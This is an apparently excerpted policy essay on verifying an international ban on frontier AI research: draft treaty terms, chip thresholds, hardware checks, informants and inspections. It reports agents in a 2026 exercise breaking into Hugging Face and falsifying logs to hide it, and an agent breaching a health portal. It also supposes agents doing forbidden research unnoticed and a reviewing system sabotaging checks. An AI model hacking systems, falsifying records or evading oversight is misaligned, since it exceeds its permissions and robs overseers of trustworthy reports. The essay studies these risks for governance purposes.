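United Nations inspectors could expose Iraq's germ-weapons programme by counting growth media because the programme used tons of it. The only bulky things AI research needs are specialised computer chips, and much of it needs surprisingly few of them. The rest is ideas, code and data, which a researcher can easily carry. A head of government who promised that such research had stopped would be vouching for thousands of people whose work leaves few physical traces.

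Many AI researchers work for private companies. This weakens the best argument that leaders know about large prohibited programmes, which is that somebody at the top has to approve the money. Leaders don't approve AI companies' budgets, so they would learn of a violation there only if the company, an informant or another government told them, or if their own officials went looking for it.

### The draft agreement

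Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate verification.

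Half of the agreement concerns chips. It measures AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those above 10²². Companies had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

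The other half restricts research, because better methods would make the chip limits useless. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year to give the same protection, and to less than one chip after three years, when governments would be policing home computers.

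The draft therefore covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must prevent. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), uses the term "restricted research" only for the work that governments would have to prevent. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

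An official could exploit that exception just like the BWC's exception for defensive research. A team that improves software for reading cancer scans might find a training method that works equally well for any AI system. The team's director could truthfully tell the head of government that the team works on cancer, without mentioning the method.

A more worrying provision of the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. The technical body would have to negotiate other ways of checking these sites. Russia's military institutes were the sites that foreign inspectors never entered, and doubts about them have lasted for more than thirty years. Secret budgets and compartmentation also make armies and intelligence agencies the easiest places to hide a project from a leader, so the provision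 would weaken checks on the projects he is least likely to know about.

### How much computing research needs

Whether inspectors could detect restricted research depends mainly on how many chips the research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 advances in training methods used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of these advances.

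One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Scher and Abecassis's draft cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | What it could do, or how easily governments could find it |
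|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | Enough for the original transformer experiments, by Barnett's estimate |
| 8 | Enough for about half of the 36 advances |
| 16 | The most that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities |
| Under 100 | Difficult to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
| 1,000 | Unclear whether governments could find it |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy to find |
| 100,000 | Easy to find |

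Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Captain Lohmann gave a film company ten times that, even before adjusting for inflation, without his superiors' knowledge. An agency with discretionary funds could easily buy a cluster of eight H100s without asking its head of government, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

But a result from eight chips may be of little use by itself. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the scale of training. A hidden team would need more chips to learn which ideas work at larger scale, and that would probably make it easier to catch.

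Scher suggests catching the team at that point. If governments monitor nearly all large clusters, reviewers can check the code of every big training run for unpublished methods. Suppose a hidden team has 20 ideas that worked on its own eight chips. It smuggles a test of each onto a monitored cluster, and reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of recognising each test. They then have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The team could run fewer tests, but then it would not know which ideas to use.

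Barnett's figures could understate or overstate the computing power a hidden programme would need. They omit failed experiments and most of the later work of proving an idea at scale, so the full effort behind an advance was probably larger than he could count. The hardware researchers used was also roughly doubling each year, and if that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. But researchers used large clusters partly because they had them, and a team short of chips would learn to use fewer. Barnett also studied only open models and only the first stage of training, so he could not include what the leading American companies do in private.

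The companies know how often small experiments mislead them, but they have not published enough for outsiders to judge. Until they do, nobody can be confident that a secret team would have to run experiments large enough to be detected. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically. This supports banning the research as well, but it also means the ban would have to work without much help from those limits.

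### Checks on chips and data centres

Other proposals rely more on hardware. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess several kinds of agreement. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that AI methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. One of their schemes would need special monitoring devices in data centres, and a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, where each could check the other's records without reading its secrets.

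*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. The first is security features inside the chips that would log the chips' activity. The second is devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The third is sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can tell whether the declared work accounts for the readings. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle each layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

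Unlike a leader's promise, these hardware checks do not depend on what he knows. A power meter would show the same excess power use whether he had ordered a secret training run or had never heard of it. If a foreign inspector and his own defence minister disagreed about a data centre, the leader could also use the readings as evidence that did not come from the minister.

However, the hardware would not catch the early stages of research. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. The devices also monitor only known data centres, and most of the devices do not yet exist in a form that could resist a determined government. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of methods needed years of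 development, although physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them share an author. Aaron Scher helped write the draft treaty, the 2024 report, the 2026 catalogue and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the six-layer scheme. The field is small, and few people from outside it have tried to find flaws in the proposals.

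### Public orders, informants and inspections

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 methods for checking a research ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three for stopping dangerous AI systems and know-how from spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective against secret projects, much as they were against the Soviet and Iraqi germ programmes.

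One of the 28 deals directly with a leader's control over subordinates. World leaders would publicly declare that taking part in restricted research is a serious offence "even if directed by a superior", and repeat this at every level of command. A researcher whose manager told him to carry on would then know that the head of government had already said the manager had no right to give that order. Foreign governments would hear the declaration too. Like Szilard's proposed broadcast, it would be risky for a leader who was running a secret project, because it would give his own staff a reason to refuse or report him.

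Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. This is less encouraging than he suggests, because Nathan Gordon, who believed he was allowed to keep his toxin, did not report it. A researcher who thinks his new training method is a medical project would ignore a general order for the same reason, so leaders would also have to describe the forbidden work specifically. Scher himself does not count the speech as verification in the usual sense.

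Scher and Abecassis's draft agreement would give informants more protection than any Soviet scientist had. Governments would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, contracts that forbade disclosure would be void, and retaliation would break the treaty. Informants could report at home or to the international body, anonymously if they wished. The draft does not offer them payment, because that might look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. Scher is more willing to pay informants in his 2026 paper, where he cites an American programme for reporting financial fraud that gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

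Inspectors would also interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Article IX of the treaty version published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would also have them track researchers' whereabouts. This resembles the census of scientists that Feld proposed in 1960 and has the same gap, because a state could recruit students before they appeared on any list. The list would be short today, since Scher and Abecassis's draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. The draft also quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

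Scher expects a legal ban to cut the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If 10,000 people had been doing it, a cut to 1 per cent would still leave the equivalent of 100, which is not far below Luan's number. A hundred people might achieve a lot if they were carefully chosen and worked in one government laboratory, though they would achieve little as scattered enthusiasts.

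The draft's rules on challenge inspections need work. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with 108 hours under the CWC. But the draft's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, whereas under the CWC an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to block it. The United States and China would both sit on the draft's council, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. A deceived leader would probably ask his security officials how to vote, and those with something to hide would tell him that the inspection endangered national secrets.

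### When AI systems do the research

All the methods that rely on people weaken as AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named for three earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, replace most such contributors, far fewer people will be left who could report a violation.

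The agents also leave fewer outward signs. Soviet weapons scientists stopped publishing good papers, which their former colleagues abroad could notice, but a copied AI system has no publication record that would show such a gap. Smaller models can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Scher points out that until AI systems can do this research alone, a secret project needs both experts and chips. After that it needs only the chips, and he already regards secret data centres as the hardest problem inspectors would face. But Baker and colleagues expect that people will still build and maintain the data centres and give the orders.

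In other ways the agents would be easier to supervise than scientists. A monitoring program could check every instruction an agent receives, every tool it uses and everything it writes, around the clock. Few people would accept such monitoring at work, but Scher notes that it raises fewer legal and moral objections when the worker is a machine. Other software could review all the code at a declared company and report only the passages that seem to break the rules. This would reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy that has blocked many inspections.

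Using software to review research records could help a leader as much as a foreign inspector. Gorbachev could not have read the laboratory notebooks of 40 to 50 sites, so he depended on Zaikov's three pages. A head of government who distrusted a summary of AI research could have software check the underlying records within days, but would still have to trust whoever had set up the software. Scher warns that a reviewing system might be open to manipulation or might try to sabotage the checks, and outside inspectors would find it hard to confirm that the right review had happened every time.

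Developers could also design the agents to obey a treaty. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a few years of work, developers could probably make systems like those of the time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. Baker and colleagues suggest that agents could also report violations. Anyone who wanted to cheat would first have to remove that behaviour, and they or their engineers could then become informants. The gain is modest, because one or two trusted engineers might be enough to remove it.

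### From an agent to a head of government

Events in 2026 give some idea of how news of an agent's misconduct travels. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in.

The agents were not doing restricted research, and no treaty applied. But the false logs are a warning that a monitoring system relying on records the agents can edit would be as weak as an audit based on Wouter Basson's own paperwork.

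AI agents may also commit violations that no person knows about, which is rare in weapons history. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a permitted medical model cheaper to train, and the agent invents and uses a general training method that the treaty forbids. It records the saving, but no researcher notices the method. The managers sincerely assure the government that the company is complying, and the head of government sincerely repeats this abroad. Nobody has deceived him, and he has not avoided the truth. Interviews and lie detectors would find nothing, because everyone would be saying what they believed. Only a check of the code or the computing records could reveal the violation.

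If a researcher does notice, he has to decide whether to tell his managers, and he faces the same temptations as Gordon's branch did with its expensive toxin. A method that halves the cost of training would be valuable, and there might be no second chance to discover it. Scher proposes, among other measures, that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is going on. This would make a large conspiracy harder, but it would not stop somebody like Viktor Karpov, who signed the Soviet reply on germ weapons knowing it was false. Scher concedes that the signed statements would fail against a highly competent adversary.

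The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would both first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, a company's lawyers and executives can decide how much to say and when. Even loyal citizens among them may prefer to finish their own investigation first.

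A foreign government may learn of an AI incident because it is the victim. According to VOA, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In a case like that, an American president could hear of the breach from the company or from the Australian government. If an agent did forbidden research inside the company's own data centre and harmed nobody abroad, he could hear of it only from the company. Known incidents are a poor guide to how quickly a leader would learn of a research violation, because they harmed outsiders and so were relatively easy to discover.

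### Talks and voluntary controls in late 2026

No government has agreed to ban AI research, but the United States and China have begun to discuss how to warn each other of accidents. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Less than a week later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI".

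In November Bessent said that the dialogue had been set up and that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

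A warning might also stop well below the two leaders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news should reach them quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A forbidden experiment would affect neither. If the channel were extended to cover research violations, the governments would have to decide which violations officials must report to the leaders themselves. Otherwise officials would decide, and some would choose not to tell their leader.

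In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House at the end of September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

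Some of these controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so they are directly relevant to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They should also help a company's directors learn what its staff and agents are doing. But none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to tell the president anything. The companies will also hire their own auditors, just as Captain Lohmann chose the man who inspected his accounts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, claims that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. That is the right question, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells this kind of assessment.

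Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than an auditor who visits. In September Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators from outside, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The draft agreement proposes something similar, except that the United States and China would supply the auditors. An evaluator invited by the company can reassure its customers, and perhaps its own government, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on that evaluator.

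### What sceptics can answer

Sceptics of a research ban can share all its supporters' fears about superintelligence and still think the ban would make matters worse. The BWC is their best example. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States had stopped. If small research projects are nearly impossible to find, an AI treaty could have the same result. Honest governments would give up their research while a dishonest one carried on, or a leader would honestly agree to stop while his own intelligence agency continued the research.

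Supporters can reply that a ban may still achieve most of what they want even if some research continues in secret. Suppose a ban cuts research to a tenth of its former level and progress slows in proportion. Hidden researchers would then take about ten years to make one year's ordinary progress, which would cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Ten years of research at the old pace would cut it by a factor of nearly 60,000 (3¹⁰). On these assumptions, governments could miss a good deal of cheating and still keep control of the chips.

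Those assumptions are generous, though. Progress is uneven, and one idea like the transformer would exceed the whole allowance. If AI systems did the research, a hidden project could grow by adding chips instead of scientists, so a fall in the number of people would matter little. The calculation also assumes that the remaining tenth is spread around the world. If one government had all of it, that government would gain an advantage its rivals had promised not to seek.

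Another serious objection is the loss of liberty. Inspectors would track scientists' jobs, read their code and perhaps follow their movements, and a government could easily use the same powers against its critics. Scher and Abecassis acknowledge this risk in their draft, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That will persuade those who believe superintelligence is close and that whoever builds it will dominate everyone else. Anyone who doubts either point would be accepting a certain loss of liberty to prevent a harm they consider uncertain.

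Sceptics can also point out that, as the draft concedes, the political will for such an agreement does not exist, the United States would be giving up its lead, and the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow. China has a reason to keep going because it is close enough to believe it can catch up. The draft responds by proposing a staged approach that starts with openness and confidence-building, but the later stages would still require each country to stop when it thought it might win.

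The objection about verification is strong against a ban that depends on leaders' promises about research, but weaker against limits on large clusters. If a leader says his country has no secret data centre with 100,000 chips, his own officials could not easily have deceived him about it, and foreign governments could probably check. But he cannot know whether anyone in his country is trying out new training methods on eight chips. A treaty could therefore ask him to guarantee compliance with the limits on large clusters. For small ones, it could ask him only to show what laws he has passed, which informants he has protected and which sensitive data centres he has let outsiders examine.
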